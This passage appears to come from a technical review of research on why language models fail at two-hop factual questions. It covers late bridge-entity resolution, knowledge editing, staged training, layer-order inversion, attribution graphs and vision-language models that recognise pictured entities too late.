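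Yao and colleagues, however, cite earlier work which found that where researchers locate a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. An edit in the lower layers might also be in the right place but fail because the "Spain" that the model works out from "the country where Barcelona is located" differs from the "Spain" it forms on reading the name, and so doesn't trigger the edit. The formula covers this case too, since G would again be 0.

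### The same second fact in different questions

If the upper layers lack a fact, the model should fail every question that needs it as the second hop. Yao and colleagues checked this with Biran and colleagues' queries, after removing likely shortcuts. They divided the failures into two groups. In one, the model correctly answered some other query with the same bridge entity and second relation, so it could use that second fact at least once. In the other, it failed every query that needed the fact. The table shows how often Patchscopes could read each item in LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and the average first layer at which the item was readable.

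| Item and token | Correct | Failed, but the second fact works elsewhere | Failed, and the second fact never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at t1 | 63.1%, layer 6.3 | 75.2%, layer 6.0 | 48.7%, layer 8.2 |
| Bridge entity at t2 | 67.8%, layer 13.2 | 59.8%, layer 9.8 | 17.7%, layer 21.1 |
| Second relation at t2 | 66.9%, layer 14.0 | 49.0%, layer 13.8 | 28.1%, layer 13.7 |
| Target entity at t2 | 56.5%, layer 18.8 | 22.7%, layer 20.7 | 18.3%, layer 18.0 |

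The middle column counts against the late-resolution account. The model can use the second fact, and the bridge entity generally arrives no later than in correct answers, but the target still rarely forms. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the bridge entity did arrive slightly later at t2, at layer 9.5 instead of 7.9, but that still leaves most of the layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity is present but too weak to trigger the second lookup. In LLaMA, the second relation is also readable less often, so the model may lack one of the two inputs it needs for that lookup.

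The last column looks more like a problem of lateness. The bridge entity seldom reaches t2, and when it does, it first appears there around layer 21. But it was often readable at t1 by about layer 8, so the delay seems to occur in moving it from t1 to t2. Yao and colleagues call this a propagation failure. To test it, they copied the state at t1 into t2, which usually repaired this group better than back-patching did. Back-patching did better on the failures whose second fact worked elsewhere.

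The grouping depends partly on the dataset. A fact that appears in only one or two queries has little chance to work in another query, so the last column probably includes some facts that the model could use in questions outside the dataset. The groups also contain different facts, and obscure facts could be both harder to carry and harder to look up.

The layers above the bridge can often do the second lookup. In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues changed the bridge entity at the last token, for example from France to China in a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country. The answer changed to match in 85.4% of cases in LLaMA 3 8B Instruct and 97.3% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. When they replaced the second relation instead, the answer changed to match in only about 56% of cases.

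Yao and colleagues then designed training examples that make a model use a new fact in both roles. Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. One example describes three people wearing different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another assigns countries to the pages of a book and asks for the page with that person's country. On MQuAKE questions, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct scored 65.4% after this training and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the bare facts, although it recalled the individual facts about equally well (93.5% and 93.1%). The 8B model gained more, from 27.6% to 57.3%, but the new training also improved its recall of the individual facts. Practice at using a fact appears to matter in large models too, though they depend on it less completely than the 8-layer model does.

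### Training both facts into the right order

If storage order is the problem, choosing where each fact is stored should fix it. Balesni and colleagues tried this with 693 invented chains, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the individual facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for testing.

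The researchers first trained all layers together. Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four answered the test questions at chance level. The two open models had not made even slight progress, since they assigned almost the same probability to the right answers as to answers shuffled among the questions.

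Wang and colleagues' circuit predicts this failure. The second facts in the test chains never served as second hops in training, so the model had no reason to store them in its upper layers. Balesni and colleagues' next experiment removes that explanation, at least in principle. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in stages:

1. Train only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as Russ's marriage to Hay.
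2. Train only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as Hay's birth in Showing.
3. Train all layers on the two-hop questions from the 450 demonstrated chains.

The researchers went through the stages twice so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the early ones. The second facts were now in higher layers than the first facts, with at least seven more layers above them, but accuracy on the test questions stayed at chance. The probability of the right answers rose only slightly.

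This is the most direct test of the storage explanation in a large model, and it counts against the simple version. The test is imperfect because training in stages also harmed the model's written reasoning and its recall of individual facts, so it had fewer facts to combine. But recall stayed well above zero, so the model should have had some successes if order were the only obstacle.

A more serious problem is that a model can store a fact in different layers from those where its answer becomes available. In the usual account of recall, the weights that record Russ's marriage could be in layer 8, while Hay emerges at layer 18 or later. Staged training therefore determines where the model stores the first fact without determining at which layer the bridge entity forms.

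Balesni and colleagues also tried to make the bridge entity form early. During training, they added a penalty whenever the state at the end of the bridge's description, after layer 10 of 32, did not represent the bridge entity. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions, but the bridge entity still did not form on new ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. The result therefore doesn't show whether forming the bridge entity early would have helped.

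Their argument that facts stored at random depths would give about 50% accuracy needs a similar qualification. By that argument, a score at chance level rules out order as the whole explanation. But in the 8-layer transformer, the lower layers hold every fact and the upper layers hold copies of only some. The model then fails every time the second fact has no copy in the upper layers, rather than half the time, so a systematic arrangement like this one could still explain a chance-level score.

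### When one of the facts is real

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training. Over 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. Because the people were fictional, it could not have memorised the combinations or guessed them from a popular association.

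The model knew only about 65% of the second facts. If it succeeded only on questions where it knew the second fact, it answered about 31% of those correctly. This estimate is rough because the averages cover many kinds of question, but it shows that most combinations failed even when the model knew the second fact.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining, but say they cannot explain why this makes such a difference. They tested only one order, with the invented fact as the first hop and the real one as the second. If Wang and colleagues' circuit is right, models should succeed in this order, because pretraining had many chances to put facts about Scala into the upper layers, and the first fact is needed only in the lower ones. Models should fail if the first fact is real and the second is new.

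The editing results come close to testing the other order. In GPT-J, an edited fact usually worked as a first hop and almost never as a second. The difference is very large and in the predicted direction, but the comparison is imperfect because the old fact can interfere with an edited one, while an invented fact has no old version. A better test would be to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct a new fact about Scala, then ask for that fact using a real description of the language instead of its name.

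### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues offer a rival hypothesis, that the second lookup fails because of the bridge entity's form rather than its layer. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, so it builds a hidden state that gives that word a high score. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input, and the model learns to look up the city from the state that this input creates. A two-hop question requires the output of the first lookup to serve as the input to the second. If the two forms of "Hay" differ too much, the second lookup never starts, even if the second fact is in the right layer and the bridge entity is resolved early enough.

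This would explain why staged training failed, since it changed where the facts were stored but not the form of the bridge. It would also explain why written reasoning helps, because a written name is fed back to the model as input. It fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a late state for Mozart's mother is already close to the word "Maria".

However, the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the 20% success rate. "Scala" was also an output of the newly learned fact, but the model could sometimes use it to look up a creator. Facts from pretraining must therefore be accessible from more than one form of an entity, perhaps because ordinary text refers to well-known things by description as well as by name. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) provides some indirect support for the idea that form matters. It distinguishes facts that help a model infer other facts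 from "inert" ones, which the model can recall but not use in this way. Whether the model could recall a fact predicted its usefulness less well than how easily a simple linear formula could read it from the model before fine-tuning. But the inferences in that study followed statistical patterns and were not two-hop lookups.

The penalty experiment could have tested the hypothesis by comparing two versions of the penalty. One pushed the state towards the vector that the model uses to output "Hay", and the other towards the vector that it uses when "Hay" is an input token. But neither version produced the bridge entity on new questions, so the experiment did not provide that comparison.

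Back-patching can also separate the two explanations. If the bridge entity is only late, any state that clearly represents it should work once it is moved to a low enough layer. If it is in the wrong form, moving an output-like state from layer 25 to layer 5 should not help much, unless the extra layers convert it. Under this rival hypothesis, the best source layers should be those where the bridge has formed but the model has not yet turned it into a word. Frozen patches, which make a state available earlier without processing it again, should also repair fewer failures than ordinary ones.

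The existing results are mixed. In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at t1 came mostly from low source layers, as the rival hypothesis predicts, whereas those at t2 came mostly from high ones. The t2 result favours the lateness explanation, though those states may already have contained the answer. Patchscopes can also read entities from states taken from fairly high layers and inserted into low ones, so the forms that states take in high and low layers cannot be completely incompatible. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues repaired questions about a company's CEO, they also used a state from a description of the company rather than from its name, although their test of success was lenient.

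A sharper test would insert two states for John Lennon into the same failed query at the same layer, one recorded at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and the other at the end of "John Lennon". Late resolution predicts that both will work about equally well, provided the first clearly represents Lennon, while the rival hypothesis predicts that the state from the name will work much better. Shi's insertions helped nearly as much as writing the bridge entity in the question, but they fit both explanations because they used only states from sentences that named the entity.

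### When the prompt contains every fact

Both explanations are about facts stored in the model's weights, so neither accounts for failures when the prompt supplies every fact. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* gives a person's birth year only by naming someone else born in the same year. It produced many such failures with prompts of about 100 tokens.

The test covered transformers and other designs with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. When the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, every model trained on one trillion tokens found it at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of chance (33.3%). The exceptions were the 8B transformers, which scored about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

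Lateness seems unlikely to be the obstacle here. The birth years come before the statements that link other people to them, so a model could look up the year as soon as it reads that two people were born in the same year. That would leave only one lookup for the question. An 8B transformer with 32 layers has more than enough layers to do this.

The 8B models seem to lack training in combining facts. *Physics of Language Models* describes earlier work in which a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic multi-hop task after training on examples of it. The 8B models had seen far more text, but perhaps few passages where chaining facts in this way helped predict the next token.

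Models with more training can do better at the same size. Balesni and colleagues put the facts for one test chain and ten unrelated chains in the prompt, in random order, and Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning or fine-tuning. The recent models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no two-hop errors when the prompt supplied the facts. Those models can chain two facts, so their failures from memory must involve how they store or retrieve them. A weaker model's two-hop failures may have nothing to do with stored facts. Giving Biran and colleagues' six models the same queries with both facts in the prompt would show how many of their failures need an explanation based on layers.

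## Questions whose answer appears before the bridge entity

The late-resolution account assumes that a model works through a question in order, first identifying John Lennon and then using him to find Yoko Ono. Longer questions give this assumption a harder test. "The capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born is" takes four facts, which lead from the song to Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. If the model works in order, each entity should appear at a higher layer than the one before it.

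Liu and colleagues call this expectation the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis. They tested it on MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops that lists every intermediate entity.

### The order in longer chains

The table covers questions that Llama 3 8B (32 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) answered correctly and whose separate facts they also got right. It gives the first layer, on average, at which Patchscopes found the first bridge entity at t1 and the answer at t2. For the filtered figures, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of each question's readings that most resembled the question.

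| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge at t1 | Answer at t2 | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

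On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer is readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In the example, the answer, Tokyo, would appear at "is" in an earlier layer than the first bridge, Lennon, appears at "Imagine". At t2 alone, the order is completely reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge (Japan) at 6.1, the second (Ono) at 13.2 and the first (Lennon) at 19.4.

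The inversion also shows up in individual questions. Among the 116 four-hop questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared strictly before the bridge in 70%. The share was 46% for three-hop questions and 37% for two-hop questions.

This result is evidence against the claim that models always resolve hops in order. It doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues' measurements, because they studied only two-hop queries, where the averages keep the expected order in both models. In GPT-J, the averages keep that order at every length. The result covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether late bridge entities cause failures. Still, it makes extending the two-hop account to four-hop failures risky, because that would assume the model used up its layers on the first three hops.

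### Broad recall followed by extraction

Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. This extends the usual account of single-fact recall, in which enrichment is followed by extraction.

In their version, recall happens in two directions. In what they call vertical recall, the hidden state at "Imagine" gains entities from successive hops, such as Lennon and then Ono, as it moves up through the layers. Horizontal recall runs along the sentence. The state at "is" can draw on all the words before it, so the lower layers may recall Tokyo from the combination of words even if no hidden state represents Lennon. Attention in the higher layers then extracts the answer from whatever the model has recalled.

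They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. For a two-hop question x, it is

A model can reach the answer e3 to a two-hop question x by more than one route. It can chain the two facts, using e1 and r1 to find the bridge entity e2 and then e2 and r2 to find e3, or it can go directly from the question to e3. The probability that it answers e3 is approximately the sum of the contributions from these and any other routes: P(e3 | x) ≈ P(chain | x) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct | x) · P(e3 | direct, x) + other routes.

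The first term covers the route through the bridge entity, and the second covers direct recall of the answer. Liu and colleagues do not estimate the weights of the routes, so the formula describes their account without testing it. It suggests why inversion might be more common in longer questions. If each step of the chain succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 64% of the time with two hops and 41% with four. Direct recall has no extra steps, so it could supply a larger share of the correct answers to long questions, even if most two-hop answers go through the bridge entity.

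To test whether early recall at t2 affects the answer, the researchers ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the source entity's initial vector. They then repeated the normal run with one token's state at one layer replaced by its noisy counterpart, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer states at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing those at the source entity, especially in longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability much less. Disturbing the attention output at the last token in higher layers also had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, as expected if attention extracts the answer there.

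Liu and colleagues compare the early recall at t2 to intuition, because it can favour an answer without being part of the steps that lead to it. But the evidence comes from two different models. Llama 3 8B has the inversion but depends little on early states at the last tokens. GPT-J does depend on those states, but its averages show no inversion.

On this account, the model fails because of too little early recall and too little extraction, the two weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found in failed questions. They also compared the hidden states in each long question with those in the matching one-fact questions. The states were less similar when the model got the long question wrong, and the difference grew for later hops. The model therefore seems to recall a fact less readily inside a longer question than when asked for it alone, though the comparison doesn't show why.

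This is why they interpret back-patching as making up for weak recall. On this reading, the inserted state strengthens the early signal for the answer, so the repair would work even if the bridge entity had not been late. One test would be to compare patches whose inserted state contains a readable answer but no readable bridge entity with patches whose inserted state contains a readable bridge entity but no readable answer. The late-resolution account predicts more repairs from the second group.

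Liu and colleagues also argue that layer-based accounts don't easily explain why chain of thought helps. This objection is weak because once the model writes down the bridge entity, it no longer arrives too late for the second hop.

### Early answers as noise or guesses

A mean of layer 4.2 is suspiciously low. Four-hop questions give the model more to work out than two-hop questions, so it is also odd that their answers appear about six layers earlier.

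Noise could produce a number like this, because Patchscopes has 96 chances per layer to mention an entity. Suppose that a hidden state contains no relevant information, and that one random continuation in 500 happens to mention Tokyo. The chance of at least one mention is then

1 − 0.998^96 ≈ 0.17

per layer, and the first mention would come at about layer 6 on average. Since random text mentions places more often than singers, noise alone could make the inversion grow with the number of hops if long chains in MQuAKE end in places more often than short ones do.

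The filtering results give some evidence of this. When the researchers discarded the least relevant 90% of readings across all questions together, the four-hop averages in Llama 3 8B became 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the first bridge, nearly a tie. The same filter moved the layer at which the final answer seemed readable at t1 from 4.6 to 10.3. But noise doesn't easily explain why GPT-J has no inversion on four-hop questions, unless its 42 correct answers are of a different kind.

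The early answer could also be a guess from the form of the question. The phrase "the capital of the country" alone makes a few large cities likely, whichever song the question mentions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites work that describes the lower layers as statistical guessers, which favour common words until higher layers use the context. A similarity filter wouldn't remove such guesses, because text about a capital city resembles a question about one. The model is also more likely to answer a four-hop question correctly when the answer is easy to guess, and Liu and colleagues did not remove questions with shortcuts.

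Their intervention somewhat supports this reading for Llama 3 8B. The replaced states differed from the originals only in the information that came from the source entity. If the early "Tokyo" at t2 came from "Imagine" and influenced the answer, replacing those states should have done more damage. A direct test would be to change only the song, so that the correct answer becomes Paris. If Tokyo is still readable at layer 4, it was a guess.

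Liu and colleagues could accept much of this, since they count shortcuts as a form of direct recall. But a lucky guess about capitals is weaker evidence about how models combine facts than direct recall of the answer to this particular question.

### Whether more hops use more layers

If a model took one step after another, questions with more steps should occupy more of its layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to some point in the text, then measured how much this changed the later layers' outputs at the tokens after that point. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l, their depth score is

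d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l.

The score is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters, so it rises if the model relies more on its upper layers. It did not rise with the number of hops on MQuAKE, using 20 random questions for each number of hops, or with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

The researchers also examined individual questions by replacing a token's state at each layer with an uninformative average, to find out how many layers the model needed it for. In arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B needed the tokens for every step until about the middle of its 32 layers, and it did not need the tokens for later steps for any longer than those for earlier steps. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the upper half of the layers still showed little useful computation. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they also used no more for later steps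 than for earlier ones.

These results count against the idea that extra hops push computation into later and later layers until the model runs out of them. They give more support to another part of the late-resolution account, that information formed in a late layer is hard to pass on to later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the upper half at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. If this also holds for recalled facts, a representation of Lennon that forms at "Imagine" in layer 60 of 80 would be nearly useless at "is", because the remaining 20 layers would pass on little of it.

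But that limit is probably too high to explain most of Biran and colleagues' failures, since the bridge entity first appeared well below the middle layer on average. Csordás and colleagues also measured the drop on ten grade-school math problems, and models may use their layers differently for those than for questions about songs and spouses.

The finding about hops is also less decisive than it sounds. One more lookup might take only a few of the 80 layers and hardly change a weighted average. The researchers chose questions at random, so the model may never have completed the chain on some of them. They also split earlier from later tokens at a point within the answer, so the score may partly reflect how the model continues an answer it has already begun, after the lookups are over.

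*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar negative result for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models used about the same share of their layers for competition mathematics as for completing everyday sentences, and training them to write long chains of thought didn't change this. But the measures were unstable. By one measure, a 28-layer model's effective depth was layer 1 on one set of mathematics problems and layer 24 on another.

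Curth and colleagues argue that such tests are not controlled enough to detect a change in depth, and used a stricter one. Each prompt was a short story linking people by two to ten family relations, and the model had to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

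Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When the training could change every weight, the models learned to use more layers for longer chains, and they did worse on chains longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had no spare layers. When the training made only limited changes to the attention sublayers, the right answer became readable at about the same depth for every chain length, and the models could handle chains of 11 to 15 relations.

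This is the clearest case here of models that may have run out of layers, but special training made them work that way, and the prompt contained every fact. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more layers for later steps. Transformers can therefore learn to carry out successive steps in successive layers, though ordinary training on text seems to encourage this only weakly.

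### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Patchscopes and depth scores give little direct evidence of which route a model took to a particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace these routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for the model's MLP sublayers out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then made an attribution graph, which maps how strongly the features activate one another and raise the score of the next word.

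The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains the expected two-step route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. It also contains connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

Attribution graphs describe the substitute model, so the researchers checked the two-step route in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct effect of Dallas on the answer was too weak to prevent the change. This is strong evidence that the model uses the bridge entity. But we can't tell from it how much each route normally contributes,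 because the researchers set the strength of the California features themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. If that is typical, sorting correct answers into those that use the bridge entity and those that use a shortcut is misleading, because one answer can depend on both. Biran and colleagues' filters remove queries where a shortcut alone is enough, but a weaker shortcut could still contribute to the remaining answers. Some failures could likewise combine a bridge entity that appears late with a shortcut too weak to make up for it.

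The graphs often contain important features in all layers at the last token, but mostly in the lower layers at earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues infer that information from earlier tokens often reaches the last token in early layers, and that much of the remaining computation happens there. This agrees with the finding that the upper layers at earlier tokens have little influence on later tokens. However, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes.

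Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without building a substitute. They picked 23 neurons with clear descriptions from the 257 that were influential for the Dallas question, and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. The Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21 (numbered from 0 to 31), those that promote capitals in general are in layers 17 to 23, and those that promote "Austin" are in layers 30 and 31. This looks more like the expected order than an inversion, although neurons that promote a particular word tend to be in the last few layers anyway.

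Changing the activity of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. The state is the bridge entity, so this is the same mistake that Yu and colleagues found when LLaMA 2 7B answered "Maria" instead of "Leopold". Layers well above the middle can therefore affect whether a model completes the second hop, even if this neuron only promotes capitals and doesn't store which city is the capital of Texas.

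In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) checked for the bridge entity on a larger scale by making attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B for 100 questions about capitals. The bridge entity was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. A language model grouped the features by their descriptions and found a group for the bridge entity in 97 graphs. The researchers found bridge features in two more graphs by hand. Doubling the activity of these features raised the probability of the right answer, and switching them off lowered it, whether or not the model had answered correctly before.

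The effect on wrong answers is hard to explain by timing alone. Doubling a feature's activity leaves it in the same layer, so the improvement can't come from the bridge entity appearing earlier. In those failures, the bridge entity seems to have formed early enough for the model to use it, but too weakly, as Yao and colleagues suggested for some of the failures they studied. However, a higher probability doesn't necessarily make the right answer the top one. Capitals are also a favourable subject, because half of the questions had a country as the bridge entity, and models handled countries far better than years in Yang and colleagues' tests.

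## Images recognised too late to recall facts about them

A question about a picture can also need two hops. For example, to name the country where a photographed glacier is found, a model must first recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. The picture takes the place of the source entity, the glacier is the bridge entity and Argentina is the target entity. As in the question about "Imagine", the name of the bridge entity never appears in the prompt.

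Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, studied models that take both images and text. Several could name a famous person in a picture and answer questions that gave the person's name, but often failed when the question referred only to the picture. Cohen and colleagues suggested that recognition takes so many layers that too few remain for the second hop. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested this idea on 14 models.

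### How a picture enters a language model

A common design joins an image encoder to an existing language model, known as the backbone. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the steps. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector v_i. An adapter, which can be a single matrix or a small neural network, converts that vector to the size that the language model uses for its tokens:

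p_i = proj(v_i)

The language model then receives the sequence

p_1, …, p_m, e_1, …, e_n,

where the e vectors are the ordinary token vectors of the question. It processes the image tokens in the same layers as the words. LLaVA-1.5 7B, which uses LLaMA 2 7B as its backbone, has 576 image tokens per picture and 32 layers.

In the usual account of recall, a language model's lower layers add facts about an entity when they receive its name. When the model receives an image instead, it may not recognise the entity until those layers have run, which is too late for them to add the facts. But the image encoder has its own layers, so the image tokens could already identify the entity when they reach the language model.

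### Naming an entity and showing it

Venhoff and colleagues collected 15,000 questions about entities pictured on Wikipedia. They first asked each vision-language model to name the entity and discarded the question if it got the name wrong. The model then answered from the picture, while its text-only backbone answered from the name. Testing continued until each model and its backbone had answered 1,000 valid questions. Models that learned from images throughout their training, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, have no separate backbone, so their text score evidently comes from the same model.

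The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for a second run with chain of thought.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, chain of thought | Picture, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
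| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without chain of thought, 11 of the 14 models did worse when given the picture. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, but several other drops are small. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone could produce the two-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Scores are also hard to compare across models, because each model answered only questions about entities it could name.

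The drop in the LLaVA models could also come from fine-tuning, since their developers trained the language model along with the adapter and may have damaged some of its stored facts. Cohen and colleagues controlled for this by asking the same model each question twice, once with the name and once with the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly from the name and 27.6% from the picture, so damage to the stored facts can't be the whole explanation. The drop was 12 points in LLaVA-1.6 34B and only four in Qwen2-VL.

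Models other than LLaVA also have this problem. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In 13 to 21% of the questions, the model recognised the entity in the picture but gave the right answer only when the question named it. The recognition test was easier than Venhoff and colleagues' because it asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture showed a particular palace.

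### Which layers supply the fact

Venhoff and colleagues next compared three models with large drops (LLaVA-MORE 8B, LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaVA-1.5 13B) with two that had almost none (Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B). They used attribution patching, which estimates how much each sublayer contributes to an answer without having to replace its output in a separate run:

1. Run the model on a question that it answers correctly, and record every sublayer's output.
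2. Add random noise to the initial vectors of the entity's name or of the image tokens, run the model again, and measure how far its prediction has moved. Call this distance D.
3. Compute the gradient G of D with respect to each sublayer's output h in the noisy run. The gradient describes how D would respond to a small change in that output.
4. Score each sublayer at each token as |G · (h_clean − h_noisy)|.

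A high score means that restoring the sublayer's original output should change D a lot. The scores are approximate because the method assumes that D changes in proportion to the output.

When the models received a name, they relied on two groups of sublayers, one in the lower layers at the name and one in the middle and upper layers at the last token. Given a picture, Gemma and Qwen relied on the same two groups, but the three LLaVA models relied only on the group at the last token, as if the lower layers had not looked up the entity.

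The researchers used 100 correct answers per model, however, so the LLaVA results show how these models succeed. The models can evidently retrieve some facts without using the lower layers at the image tokens. This resembles the second route Nief and colleagues found in text, where a model recalls a fact at the last token. The upper layers hold usable facts but seem to be a poorer source than the lower ones.

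### When the entity becomes available

To find out when each model recognises the entity, Venhoff and colleagues used 2,500 images from 50 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with a factual question about each. At every layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the image's class from the average hidden state of the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the lower layers and rose sharply from the middle upwards, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high at every layer.

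The probes read the question's tokens, so they show when information about the entity has reached the question. The image tokens may have contained it much earlier. In the condition a < c ≤ s, the probes therefore come closer to measuring c, the layer where the information is transferred, than a, the layer where the bridge forms.

Cohen and colleagues separated these steps more directly. They asked a model to name the entity in one picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced all the image tokens' states with those from another picture. If information from the first picture had not yet reached the question's tokens, the model should name the second entity. LLaVA-1.5 7B always named the second entity when the replacement was made at any layer up to 14, and switched to the first at about layer 20 of 32. The information that determines the answer therefore reaches the question's tokens above the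 middle of the model, which leaves about 12 layers to recall the fact.

They then froze the image tokens in an early state through layer 20, so the language model could not update them in those layers. LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities with one image encoder and over 30% with another. The encoder had already supplied enough information to recognise those entities.

Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy in the two versions of LLaVA-MORE dropped by 18 points for entities that the model could recognise from early states, and by 15 and 17 points for the rest. If late recognition caused the drop, the early-recognised entities should have suffered less. As a share of accuracy with names, their drop was slightly smaller (41% against 44%, and 44% against 50%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity of these entities is available early but doesn't reach the question in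 time, similar to the failures in text that Yao and colleagues attributed to propagation.

Later work by Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) also complicates the contrast that Venhoff and colleagues found. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, they gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma gave the answer stored in its weights 2% of the time when the building was named and 83% of the time when it was pictured. Attention to the false statement suppressed recall in the lower layers when the building was named, but recall was almost unaffected when it was pictured.

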